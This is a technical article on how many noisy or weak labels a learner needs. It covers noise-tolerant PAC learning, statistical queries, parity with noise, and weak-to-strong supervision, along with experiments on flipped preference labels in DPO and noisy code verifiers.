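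For instance, suppose 40 percent of travelers are calm and 5 percent are calm smugglers. If 49 percent of labels are wrong, the fraction of travelers who are calm and have the label "smuggler" is

0.05 × 0.51 + 0.35 × 0.49 = 0.197

If every calm traveler were innocent, the fraction would be 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.196. The official subtracts this from 0.197 and divides the difference by 1−2η = 0.02, which gives the correct answer, 0.05.

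As with disagreement rates, the division also multiplies any sampling error by 50. To answer a query to within α, she must measure the noisy average to within about α(1−2η), which takes on the order of

1/(α²(1−2η)²)

labels. She can use the same sample for many queries, so the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible queries.

Kearns's formula for a general query treats inputs differently depending on whether their labels can affect the answer. Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, found a simpler one. Let A be the average with the noisy labels, and B the average after the official reverses every noisy label. Then the average with correct labels is

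((1−η)A − ηB) / (1−2η)

In the example, A is 0.197, and B, the fraction of travelers who are calm and have the label "innocent", is 0.203. The formula gives (0.51 × 0.197 − 0.49 × 0.203)/0.02 = 0.05, as before.

The formula works because A and B both mix the same two averages, one with all labels correct and the other with all labels wrong. A weights them by 1−η and η, and B by η and 1−η. Solving these two equations gives the average with correct labels.

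### How many classes this covers, and at what price

Kearns found that practically every class with a known efficient learner for correct labels also has one that uses only statistical queries. Sometimes the learner can calculate the rule directly from the answers to its queries. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the correct rule is a half-space whose boundary passes through the center. The true error of any other such half-space is the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180 degrees, so a true error of 0.1 means an angle of 18 degrees. A learner can measure the errors of a few half-spaces pointing in different directions and use the angles to work out the correct one.

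A fast learner can need many more labels. For lists of traits, Aslam and Decatur describe a learner that estimates, for each of n traits, the fraction of travelers who are smugglers and lack that trait. It puts the trait on its list if the estimate is at most ε/(2n). With 100 traits, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.49, the official has to measure each noisy average to within 0.00001, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 38 billion labels. The Chernoff bound for disagreement minimization gives 3.6 million. But the official can process the 38 billion labels in a few trillion simple steps, while no computer could minimize disagreements by checking all 10^30 possible lists.

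More careful algorithms sometimes need fewer labels. Kearns gives one for the case where only k of the n traits are on the correct list. It chooses traits one at a time, each time picking one that rules out a large share of the innocent travelers the current list would still stop. The number of labels then grows with the logarithm of n, but also with the cube of k.

### Searching for the noise rate

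Reversing the noise requires a good estimate of η. If the official in the example thinks the noise rate is 0.48, she calculates that 12.5 percent of travelers, instead of 5 percent, are calm smugglers.

Kearns handles this by trying many guesses for η. The official runs the learning algorithm once for each guess, then tests the resulting rules on fresh noisy labels and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. She can use the same measured averages in every run, so extra guesses add computing time but require few extra labels. Kearns spaces the guesses evenly, with gaps of order α(1−2η_b)², so the number of runs is on the order of 1/(α(1−2η_b)²).

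Aslam and Decatur proved that the guess only has to be within about α(1−2η) of the true noise rate. This allows wide gaps between guesses when η is small, with narrow ones only near one half. The number of runs falls to order

(1/α) ln(1/(1−2η_b))

For α = 0.01 and η_b = 0.49, ignoring constants, that is about 390 runs instead of 250,000. The total running time then grows with the inverse square of the advantage, up to logarithmic factors. It can't grow more slowly, because the learner has to read the labels, and Simon's lower bound shows that the number needed grows at least that fast.

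### Correcting the loss

The same formula can be used to train neural networks, which learn by reducing a *loss*. This is a penalty for each example that depends on the network's answer and the label. Aslam and Decatur's derivation applies to any numerical function of a labeled example, including a loss. The *corrected loss* for one noisy example is

((1−η) × loss for the given label − η × loss for the opposite label) / (1−2η)

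Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss for the correct label.

Suppose a network gives a traveler a 90 percent probability of being a smuggler. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, which is 0.105 for "smuggler" and 2.303 for "innocent". At η = 0.49, the corrected losses are −53.7 and 56.1. If the traveler is a smuggler, the label is "smuggler" 51 percent of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.51 × (−53.7) + 0.49 × 56.1. With unrounded losses, this equals 0.105, the original loss for "smuggler".

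The average is right, but individual values vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 55. Measuring the average loss with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 30 million labels, compared with about 36,000 at a noise rate of 0.25.

The correction can also fail when a network is large enough to memorize its training labels. As the network becomes more confident in answers that match the noisy labels, its average corrected loss can fall without limit, even if it hasn't learned the correct rule. The correction gives the right average for any fixed set of answers, but not for answers chosen to fit those particular labels.

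For a simple count of disagreements, the correction reduces to the earlier formula for estimating true error. It doesn't change the ranking of rules, so it doesn't make disagreement minimization easier.

### Parity, where averages reveal nothing

Angluin and Laird left open whether any class is easy to learn from correct labels but infeasible to learn with a reasonable amount of noise. The leading candidate is *parity*, the earlier rule that smugglers show an odd number of the traits on a secret list. As before, every combination of n traits is equally common.

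With correct labels, the official can find the list by adding travelers together. The sum of two travelers is an imaginary traveler with the traits that only one of them has. This imaginary traveler is a smuggler if exactly one of the two is. Suppose the secret list is "nervous" and "violin". A nervous traveler with a violin is innocent, and a calm one with a violin and a hat is a smuggler. Their sum is nervous and wears a hat but has no violin, and is therefore a smuggler.

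The official can add the right travelers together to construct one who shows only a single trait, then use the label to determine whether that trait is on the list. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve a system of linear equations, and it takes polynomial time.

Statistical queries don't work for parity. Any two different lists give the same answer for exactly half of all travelers, so a list with one wrong trait does no better than a completely wrong one, and the official can't improve her list gradually. Kearns proved that, for any query, the variance of the answer across all possible secret lists is at most 1/2^(n+2). With 60 traits, the standard deviation is less than one part in two billion, so an answer with any practical tolerance is consistent with almost every list. His proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about computing.

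Jackson's *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* shows that any learner that answers statistical queries by averaging over examples takes time of order 2^n to learn parity on n bits, even when the labels are correct.

### Adding noisy labels together

*On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) notes that a number of examples proportional to n is enough in principle to find the secret list, even with a noise rate near one half. By the Chernoff argument, order n/(1−2η)² labels are enough, because every wrong list has a true error of one half. For 60 traits and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 446,000 labels at η = 0.49. But the official would have to compare about 10^18 lists.

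Gaussian elimination is fast, but adding travelers also adds up the errors in their labels. The label of a sum is right only if an even number of the original labels are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that a sum of k labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1−2η)^k / 2

so its advantage is (1−2η)^k. Two labels that are each 51 percent accurate give a sum that is 50.02 percent accurate. With four labels, the advantage is 0.02⁴, or 1.6 × 10^−7, and averaging out the noise takes about 4 × 10^13 such sums. Ordinary Gaussian elimination with 60 traits can add dozens of labels together, which leaves almost no advantage.

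Blum and colleagues therefore start with far more travelers than necessary, so that they can find useful sums with few terms. Their algorithm divides the traits into *a* blocks of *b* traits each. It sorts the travelers into groups that match exactly on the last block, then picks one traveler from each group and adds it to the others in the group. The resulting sums have no traits in that block. The algorithm repeats this with the next block until only one block is left.

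Each remaining sum combines 2^(a−1) original travelers. If the official starts with a × 2^b travelers, there is about a 63 percent chance that one of the sums shows only the first trait. That sum's label is a very weak clue about whether the trait is on the secret list. The official repeats the process with new travelers until a majority vote of these labels is reliable, and finds the other traits in the same way.

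Using more blocks makes a useful sum easier to find, but each sum then contains more labels and so has a smaller advantage. The next table shows this trade-off for 60 traits by dividing the number of travelers in one round by the square of the sum's advantage, ignoring the constant needed for a reliable vote.

| Blocks | Labels in each sum | Travelers per round | Total at η = 0.25 | Total at η = 0.49 |
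|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 billion | 3.4 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.1 million | 8.1 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 4 | 8 | 131,072 | 8.6 × 10^9 | 2.0 × 10^32 |

Three blocks are best at 25 percent noise and two at 49 percent. At 49 percent, the official needs about 30 billion times as many labels as the Chernoff bound requires.

For a fixed noise rate, the best number of blocks grows slowly with n, and the algorithm takes 2^O(n/log n) steps, which is only slightly faster than checking all 2^n lists. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their running time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1/2−η), so it doesn't meet Angluin and Laird's definition of efficiency. Jackson points out that fixing the number of blocks makes the running time polynomial in 1/(1/2−η), though it is then exponential in n.

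The algorithm runs in polynomial time at any fixed noise rate if the official knows that the secret list uses only the first log n × log log n of the n traits, up to a constant factor. Statistical queries, which rely on averages, can't learn this class of lists efficiently. The algorithm settled a theoretical question by showing that some classes can be learned efficiently with noise even though averages aren't enough.

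### Is parity with noise really hard?

Nobody has proved that the problem is computationally hard, but researchers in cryptography and learning theory assume it is. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call this a foundational assumption in cryptography, where several kinds of encryption depend on it. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the secret list at a fixed noise rate between zero and one half, and derives from this that another learning problem is also hard.

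Knowing that the secret list is short helps, but perhaps not enough. There are at most about n^k ways to choose k secret traits from n. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* gives a faster method, with running time of order (ηn/k)^k, where η is the noise rate. But it improves on earlier methods only when η is between about k/n and √(k/n), so it doesn't help when labels are barely better than chance. For ten secret traits out of 1,000, that range is 1 to 10 percent.

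AI systems have recently made progress on a cryptography problem separate from parity with noise. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reports that Anthropic announced a new way to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers are related to this lattice problem.

### A smaller gap for half-spaces

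For half-spaces, fast algorithms exist at every noise rate below one half, but the known ones need more labels than disagreement minimization does. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies half-spaces with a *margin* γ. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and none is within γ of the boundary.

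If the noise rate η is fixed and ε is the excess noisy error, about 1/(γ²ε) labels are enough in principle, but the fast algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²). It starts with a provisional boundary and repeatedly adjusts it using the difference between each label, counted as +1 or −1, and the boundary's current prediction multiplied by 1−2η. These differences average to zero on inputs where the prediction is right, and they move the boundary in the right direction where it is wrong.

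But the average is zero only over many labels. Each label still moves the boundary at random, even where the provisional rule is right, and with m labels the total effect is of order 1/√m. Disagreement minimization avoids most of this randomness by comparing rules only where they differ, but the fast algorithm doesn't, so its sample size depends on 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

For a fixed true error e, the two sample sizes are of order 1/(γ²e(1−2η)²) and 1/(γ²e²(1−2η)²). The fast algorithm needs about 1/e times as many labels, and this factor doesn't grow as the labels get closer to chance. The next table gives both sizes for a margin of 0.1 and a true error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

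| Accuracy of labels | Enough in principle | Enough for the fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 million | 100 million |
| 51% | 25 million | 2.5 billion |

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that the dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable for fast algorithms. They construct a large family of half-spaces that point in nearly perpendicular directions and each contain only a small fraction of the inputs. Knowing which inputs lie in one half-space gives almost no information about which lie in another, so statistical queries can hardly distinguish them. At a noise rate of one third, an efficient learner that uses statistical queries needs at least about 1/(γ^(1/2)ε²) labels. The same bound applies to tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data.

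With a margin of 0.1 and an excess noisy error of 0.001, the formulas give 100,000 labels in principle, at least 3 million for efficient statistical query algorithms, and 100 million for the known algorithm. In their later work on Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote that they believed they could raise the lower bound to 1/(γε²), or 10 million in this example. The bound covers only statistical query algorithms, so it doesn't rule out another kind of fast algorithm that needs fewer labels. For example, Gaussian elimination can efficiently learn parity from correct labels, but statistical query algorithms can't.

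Whether the gap exists also depends on how balanced the answers are. For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, Diakonikolas and colleagues found a fast algorithm that needs order

d/(e(1−2η)²) + d/(max(p, e)²(1−2η)²)

labels, up to logarithmic factors, where e is again the true error and p is the fraction of inputs that get the rarer answer. The first term is the number needed in principle. With d = 100, e = 0.01 and labels that are 51 percent accurate, it is 25 million. If the two answers are equally common, the second term adds only 1 million. If just 2 percent of travelers are smugglers, it adds 625 million.

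## How many weak labels would a strong student need?

In this section, we assume that the supervisor's errors are random flips. For a supervisor of accuracy a, the factor 1/(1−2η)² equals 1/(2a−1)², which is roughly the number of weak labels needed to match one correct label.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Weak labels per correct label | Value of 50,000 weak labels, in correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 12,500 |
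| 60% | 25 | 2,000 |
| 55% | 100 | 500 |
| 51% | 2,500 | 20 |
| 50.1% | 250,000 | 0.2 |

A student that needs 1,000 correct labels would need about 100,000 labels from a supervisor that is right 55 percent of the time, and 2.5 million from one that is right 51 percent of the time.

The exchange rate also shows when weak labels are worth buying. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), which measured how students perform when trained on different mixtures of weak and correct labels, priced a weak label at a tenth of a correct one. At that price, weak labels are the better buy only if the supervisor is more than about 66 percent accurate. Labels that are 51 percent accurate would have to cost less than 1/2,500 as much as correct ones to be the better buy.

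These figures are rough because the constants differ from problem to problem. At 51 percent accuracy, the table gives a ratio of 2,500, but the Chernoff bound for a million rules gave about 5,000 and the luggage problem gave about 2,300. The gap was larger in the search for a six-minute window, where labels with 75 percent accuracy reduced the information by a factor of 12, compared with 4 in the table.

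The ratio also depends on how efficiently the student could have learned from correct labels. For linear rules and normally distributed inputs, order d/ε correct labels are enough, a result that Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, credit to Long. Some simple methods that tolerate noise need order d/ε² labels even when every label is correct. If the noise forces the student to switch to such a method, the ratio is the exchange rate multiplied by roughly 1/ε.

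### A student that averages

The number of weak labels a student needs is the exchange rate times the number of correct labels it would need. We can calculate both numbers for one simple student.

Suppose the student represents each question by d numbers, called features, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct rule multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. The student has to find the direction that these weights define in d-dimensional space.

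It does so by counting "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, multiplying each question's features by its label, and averaging over all n questions. Multiplying by −1 reverses the features of a "no" question, so the features of every correctly labeled question point at least slightly in the right direction. Servedio analyzed this method in 1999 and called it Averaging, according to *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026).

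With correct labels, the average has a length of √(2/π), or about 0.80, along the correct direction, which is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. A flipped label makes a question's contribution negative, so noise reduces the length to 0.80(1−2η). *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) derives the same quantity for a closely related method.

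The other d−1 directions are unrelated to the correct answer. Contributions in those directions cancel out on average, but with n questions a random remainder of about 1/√n is left in each. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remainders have a combined length of about √((d−1)/n), which is close to √(d/n) unless d is very small.

The student's direction therefore differs from the correct one by an angle whose tangent is the combined remainder divided by the useful part:

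√(d/n) / (√(2/π)(1−2η))

As with the half-spaces in the previous section, the true error ε is this angle divided by 180 degrees, so the angle is πε in radians. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (π/2) d / ((1−2η)² tan²(πε))

For a true error of 10 percent, the angle is 18 degrees and the formula becomes about 14.9 d/(1−2η)². The next table gives the number of labels needed by a student with 10 features and by one with 1,000.

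| Supervisor's accuracy | Labels needed, d = 10 | Labels needed, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 75% | 600 | 60,000 |
| 60% | 3,700 | 372,000 |
| 55% | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 51% | 372,000 | 37 million |

The number of labels needed depends on both the student and the supervisor. With 372,000 labels, a student with 10 features can learn from a supervisor that is right 51 percent of the time, but a student with 1,000 features needs one that is right 60 percent of the time.

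This student needs exactly 1/(2a−1)² weak labels for each correct label they replace, because noise shortens the useful part of the average and leaves the rest unchanged. The student doesn't need to be given the noise rate, since the shortening doesn't change the useful part's direction. Plan and Vershynin found it surprising that such a simple method works when the probability of a flip is nearly one half. Other methods have the same dependence on a. *Robust 1-Bit Compressed Sensing via Hinge Loss Minimization* (2018) derives a number of labels proportional to 1/(2a−1)² for a student that minimizes the hinge loss, a common penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers.

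Averaging isn't the best possible method, especially when the target error is small. With averaging, reducing the true error from 10 percent to 1 percent takes about 107 times as many labels. For normally distributed inputs, the fast algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues would need only about ten times as many when the two answers are equally common, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Other methods also do better than averaging when every label is correct. *Neural Networks* compares averaging, which physicists call Hebbian learning, with perceptron learning, which adjusts the weights until the rule fits all the training labels. The averaging student never fits them all, and its error falls more slowly. But fitting every label is a poor goal when 49 percent of them are wrong.

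### What the student already knows

d is best understood as the number of directions the student still has to learn. A large model may have thousands of internal features, but pretraining (its earlier training on large amounts of general data) may have arranged them so that only a few matter for a new task.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) illustrates this with recognizing a car's brand from a photograph. A model that can pick out the logo has little left to learn, while one that relies on the body's shape must combine many more features. The paper's theory of weak-to-strong training treats part of the supervisor's error as independent noise. The student error caused by this noise is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of directions the student uses for the task. The squared angle in the averaging model shrinks in the same way.

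The student doesn't need to know in advance which features matter. Plan and Vershynin show that if only s of D features affect the answer, the number of labels needed grows with s ln(2D/s) instead of D. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, this effective dimension is about 76, ignoring a constant. Their method searches among directions that rely on few features and picks the one that agrees best with the labels.

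This explains how pretraining could reduce the number of weak labels needed, but not by how much, because the formula doesn't give a value for d and a real network doesn't simply average its inputs. A developer could estimate d by training the student on correct labels. If it reached 90 percent accuracy after about 1,500 of them, it would be behaving like an averaging student with 100 features, and the formula would put the number it needs at 3.7 million labels that are 51 percent accurate. Whether this prediction held would depend on how the network handles wrong labels, which training on correct ones can't show.

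### The least accurate usable supervisor

Developers often have a fixed set of questions and want to know how good the supervisor must be. Solving the same formula for the advantage gives

1−2η ≈ √((π/2) d/n) / tan(πε)

With 50,000 labels, the minimum accuracy is as follows.

| Features to learn, d | For 10% true error | For 5% true error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 56% |
| 100 | 59% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 77% | not possible |

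A student with 1,000 features would need about 63,000 correct labels to get its error down to 5 percent, so a pool of 50,000 is too small even if every label is correct. For a target error of 10 percent, the same pool is too small once the student has more than about 3,400 features.

A supervisor below the minimum can still teach the student something. If the 50,000 labels are 51 percent accurate, the student with 10 features is right about 77 percent of the time, and the one with 1,000 features about 54 percent. Both are more accurate than their supervisor, though the second is hardly useful.

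When the supervisor is barely better than chance, the averaging student overtakes it after only about four labels per feature. With d = 1,000 and a supervisor that is right 51 percent of the time, the student needs about 4,000 labels to overtake it, but is then also right only 51 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent accuracy takes over 9,000 times as many labels. A student that beats a near-chance supervisor may therefore still have far too few labels.

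### New questions or repeated ones?

A developer with more budget can label new questions or get more labels for the old ones. Dorner and Hardt's earlier result supports labeling new questions when comparing two trained students, and the averaging model gives a similar answer for training.

Suppose each question gets k independent labels and the student averages all of them. Repeated labels reduce the randomness from flips, but they don't bring in new feature values. For a given true error, the student needs

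1 + (k−1)(1−2η)²

times as many labels in total as it would with one label per question. If it instead takes a majority vote on each question and discards the individual labels, it also loses the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one. The next table gives the additional labels needed when each question gets three.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Student averages all three | Student uses the majority vote |
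|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% more | 59% more |
| 60% | 8% more | 37% more |
| 51% | 0.1% more | 33% more |

In this model, a label for a new question always helps more than a second label for an old one. Near chance, though, the second label helps almost as much, provided the student keeps both. Relabeling is therefore useful when there are no new questions left. With only 50,000 questions and a supervisor that is right 51 percent of the time, a student with 10 features could still reach 10 percent error if it had eight independent labels for each question. A student with 1,000 features would need about 1,060 labels per question.

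*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares keeping all the labels with combining them. A student that keeps them all learns faster if its assumptions about how the labels arise are right, or if it can learn how they arise. Combining the labels slows learning but makes it less sensitive to wrong assumptions.

In most experiments, labeling new examples works better than relabeling old ones. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, trained image classifiers on a fixed budget of labels from simulated workers. In one test with ten kinds of image, each worker had a 20 percent chance of being always right and otherwise guessed at random. Their method worked best with one label per image. It estimated each worker's reliability from how often their labels matched the classifier's predictions, and gave more weight to the more reliable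 workers. An older method, which estimated reliability only by comparing workers' labels for the same image, did better with five labels per image than with one. Repeated labels can therefore help identify reliable workers, even when they aren't the best way to train.

Khetan and colleagues also proved that single labels are best when workers are at least 82.5 percent accurate. This threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, so repeated labels aren't necessarily better below it. In their experiments, single labels were still best with much less accurate workers. Single labels were also best with 35,000 real crowdsourced labels for photographs.

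*Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared language models fine-tuned on 12,000 examples labeled once with models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples labeled three times. Dorner and Hardt, who review this work, report that the larger set was better. But they add that an earlier study by Sheng and colleagues found that some decision trees learn better from repeated labels when the noise is high.

*ActiveLab* (2023) also provides evidence in favor of relabeling. In its tests on a robot navigation task, relabeling seemed vital once more than 20 percent of labels were wrong. But the task had only 2,000 training examples, so new ones were scarce, and the method chose which examples to relabel instead of relabeling each one the same number of times.

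### Asking the same model again

The calculations for repeated labels, like those for repeated searches of the same bag, assume that errors are independent. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it treats repeated labels from one expert as equivalent to labels from several. The assumption is doubtful for an AI supervisor, which may give the same answer each time.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of 30 items, so a majority vote couldn't change anything. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to vote on behalf of individual people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of people, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one did not change the error for the worst-represented group by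 a statistically detectable amount.

Making the model's answers more random doesn't necessarily help. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 random samples per question from Qwen and Llama models and looked for questions where all 15 gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, repeated labels will correct a smaller share of supervisors' errors as supervisors improve.

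A standard formula estimates how many independent votes k correlated ones are worth:

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. The student with 10 features and a pool of 50,000 questions needed about eight independent labels per question, so at this correlation repeated answers could never give it enough. It would need at least 112,000 different questions, however many times the supervisor answered each one. The paper also tried to make errors less correlated by giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy, and concluded that this doesn't work.

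Asking different models may be better, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model consistently made an error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same one on only 9.6 percent of those questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much more overlap among nine models from seven developers judging how two sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72 percent of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas independent votes would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Part of the difference may come from the number of possible wrong answers, which was large for Tan and colleagues' questions but only two for Kohli's. Two models that are both wrong are more likely to agree when there are fewer wrong answers, and on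 a yes-or-no question they must agree.

New questions can help even if the supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose it is right on 51 percent of questions, and its errors are unrelated to anything the student can detect. Relabeling a question then adds no information, but each new question still gets a label that is right or wrong independently of the others. *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets* studies an averaging student in this situation, which it calls "consistent noise" because the teacher chooses each label once, before training begins.

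If the supervisor is right 51 percent of the time and its errors are random flips, the averaging student with 10 features would need about 40 million labels to reach 99 percent accuracy, and more labels would bring its error still closer to zero. This works only because random flips shorten the average without changing its expected direction. If the supervisor's errors depended on features the student could learn, they could pull the average toward a wrong rule, and more labels would then bring the student closer to that rule.

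## Do experiments show the predicted cost?

If the inverse-square law holds in practice, a student's accuracy should depend on the number of labels, n, and the noise rate, η, only through the product n(1−2η)². Researchers could test this by varying n and η and checking whether all the results fall on a single curve when accuracy is plotted against this product.

Few experiments show how many more labels are needed to make up for noise. Most hold the number of labels fixed and raise the noise. They confirm that models can learn from very noisy labels and learn almost nothing at a noise rate of one half. Experiments on language models also tend to stop at 40 percent noise, where the law predicts that only 25 noisy labels are needed to replace each correct one.

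### Varying both the noise and the amount of data

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) came closest to the right design in *Scaling Laws Revisited*. They trained small language models from scratch on three amounts of text at seven noise levels, with three runs of each combination. Some models learned to translate English into German from 500,000 to 2 million sentence pairs, and others learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text. The researchers added noise by damaging half the tokens in up to half of the samples. They blanked out those tokens for translation and replaced them with random ones for web text.

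They then fitted a formula in which the avoidable part of the model's loss is proportional to 1/(D^β Q^γ), where D is the amount of text and Q is the share of undamaged samples. They expected γ to be about 2 for random flips, based on Angluin and Laird's law. They measured 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for web text, and concluded that models tolerate moderate damage better than the theory predicts.

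The amount of data lost to damage depends on γ/β, not γ alone. Since D^β Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, the damaged text is worth D × Q^(γ/β) of clean text. The fitted β is 0.25 for translation and 0.40 for web text, so γ/β is about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for web text. When half the samples contain damage, the web collection is worth about half its size in clean text, as if the damaged samples were useless. The translation collection is worth about 62 percent of its size.

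Damaged tokens also differ from flipped answers to a two-way question. Even at the highest noise level, three quarters of the tokens are intact, and random replacements rarely agree with one another. Flipped labels lose all their value at a noise rate of one half, where any power of Q is still above zero. At Q = 0.51, Q² is 0.26, while (2Q−1)², the factor for random flips, is 0.0004. The experiment shows a smooth trade-off between clean text and more text, but it doesn't test the law near chance.

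### Randomly flipped preferences

Developers often train language models on preference data, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers can add random classification noise by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs.

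*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) gives results for dialogues and for summaries of Reddit posts. It measures how often a model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training, so 50 percent means no improvement. The last two columns of the next table show how much of the gain above 50 percent remains after the flips.

| Model and task | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Gain left at 20% | Gain left at 40% |
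|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 86% | 56% |
| First model, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 66% | 27% |
| Second model, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 72% | 32% |
| Second model, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% | 64% | 19% |

The labels' advantage is 0.6 when 20 percent of them are flipped and 0.2 when 40 percent are. In three of the four rows, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to this advantage rather than to its square (0.36 and 0.04).

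This doesn't contradict the law, which concerns the number of labels needed for a given accuracy. DPO could produce this pattern because, at the start of training, a pair pushes the model equally hard whichever answer is labeled "preferred", so random flips multiply the average push by 1−2η. The model then moves less far in the right direction over the same number of training steps. Longer training or larger steps could make up for the weaker push, but only more labels can reduce the randomness that the flips add.

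Results for Dr.DPO, a variant designed to be less sensitive to wrong labels, suggest that much of DPO's loss comes from the weaker push or from other features of training. With 40 percent of labels flipped, Dr.DPO still won 82.9 percent of comparisons on summaries for the first model, while DPO won 56.1 percent. Both methods used labels with the same noise rate, so the labels must have contained more information than DPO used.

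Correcting for the noise rate recovers only part of the loss in performance. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with 10 to 30 percent of preferences flipped and compared them head-to-head with a DPO model trained on the original labels. DPO trained on the flipped labels won 40.7 percent of the time on average. rDPO, which uses the corrected loss described earlier and is given the flip rate, won 45.3 percent, closing about half the gap to 50 percent. The correction restores the strength of the average update but does not remove the randomness. The paper's own method won 53 to 55 percent, with its best result at the highest flip rate. Since it beat a model trained on better labels, it must improve DPO in ways unrelated to the flips.

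*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) covers more noise rates. A DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters picked the preferred answer 63.3 percent of the time when trained without added flips, 62.3 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped, 62.9 percent with 20, 58.5 percent with 30 and 57.0 percent with 40. According to the law, labels with 40 percent flipped are as useful as a twenty-fifth as many unflipped ones. The results don't include a model trained on a twenty-fifth of the original pairs, which would test this.

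The labels in these experiments may be closer to chance than the flip rates alone would make them, because human preferences already contain mistakes. When one source of random flips follows another, their advantages multiply. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, their advantage is 0.5. Flipping 40 percent of them multiplies that by 0.2, which leaves an advantage of 0.1, so the model trains on labels that are 55 percent accurate instead of 60 percent.

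Other studies use a similar range. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) tests flip rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent on Llama-2-7B. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead flips labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, at rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent. The 50 percent condition is a useful control because its labels are coin tosses. Even at that rate, one version of the method became slightly more accurate with added noise, which the paper attributes to less overfitting. Good accuracy after training on noisy labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned anything from them.

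### Verifiers that make random mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers and a *verifier* marks each one right or wrong. For computer programs, the verifier usually runs a set of tests. The verifier's true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, J, corresponds to the advantage. If both kinds of mistake have probability η, then J = 1−2η.

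In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with a verifier that made random mistakes. The model went through the problems twice and wrote eight answers to each problem each time, so it received about 164,000 rewards. Before training, it solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The results are averages over five runs.

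| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

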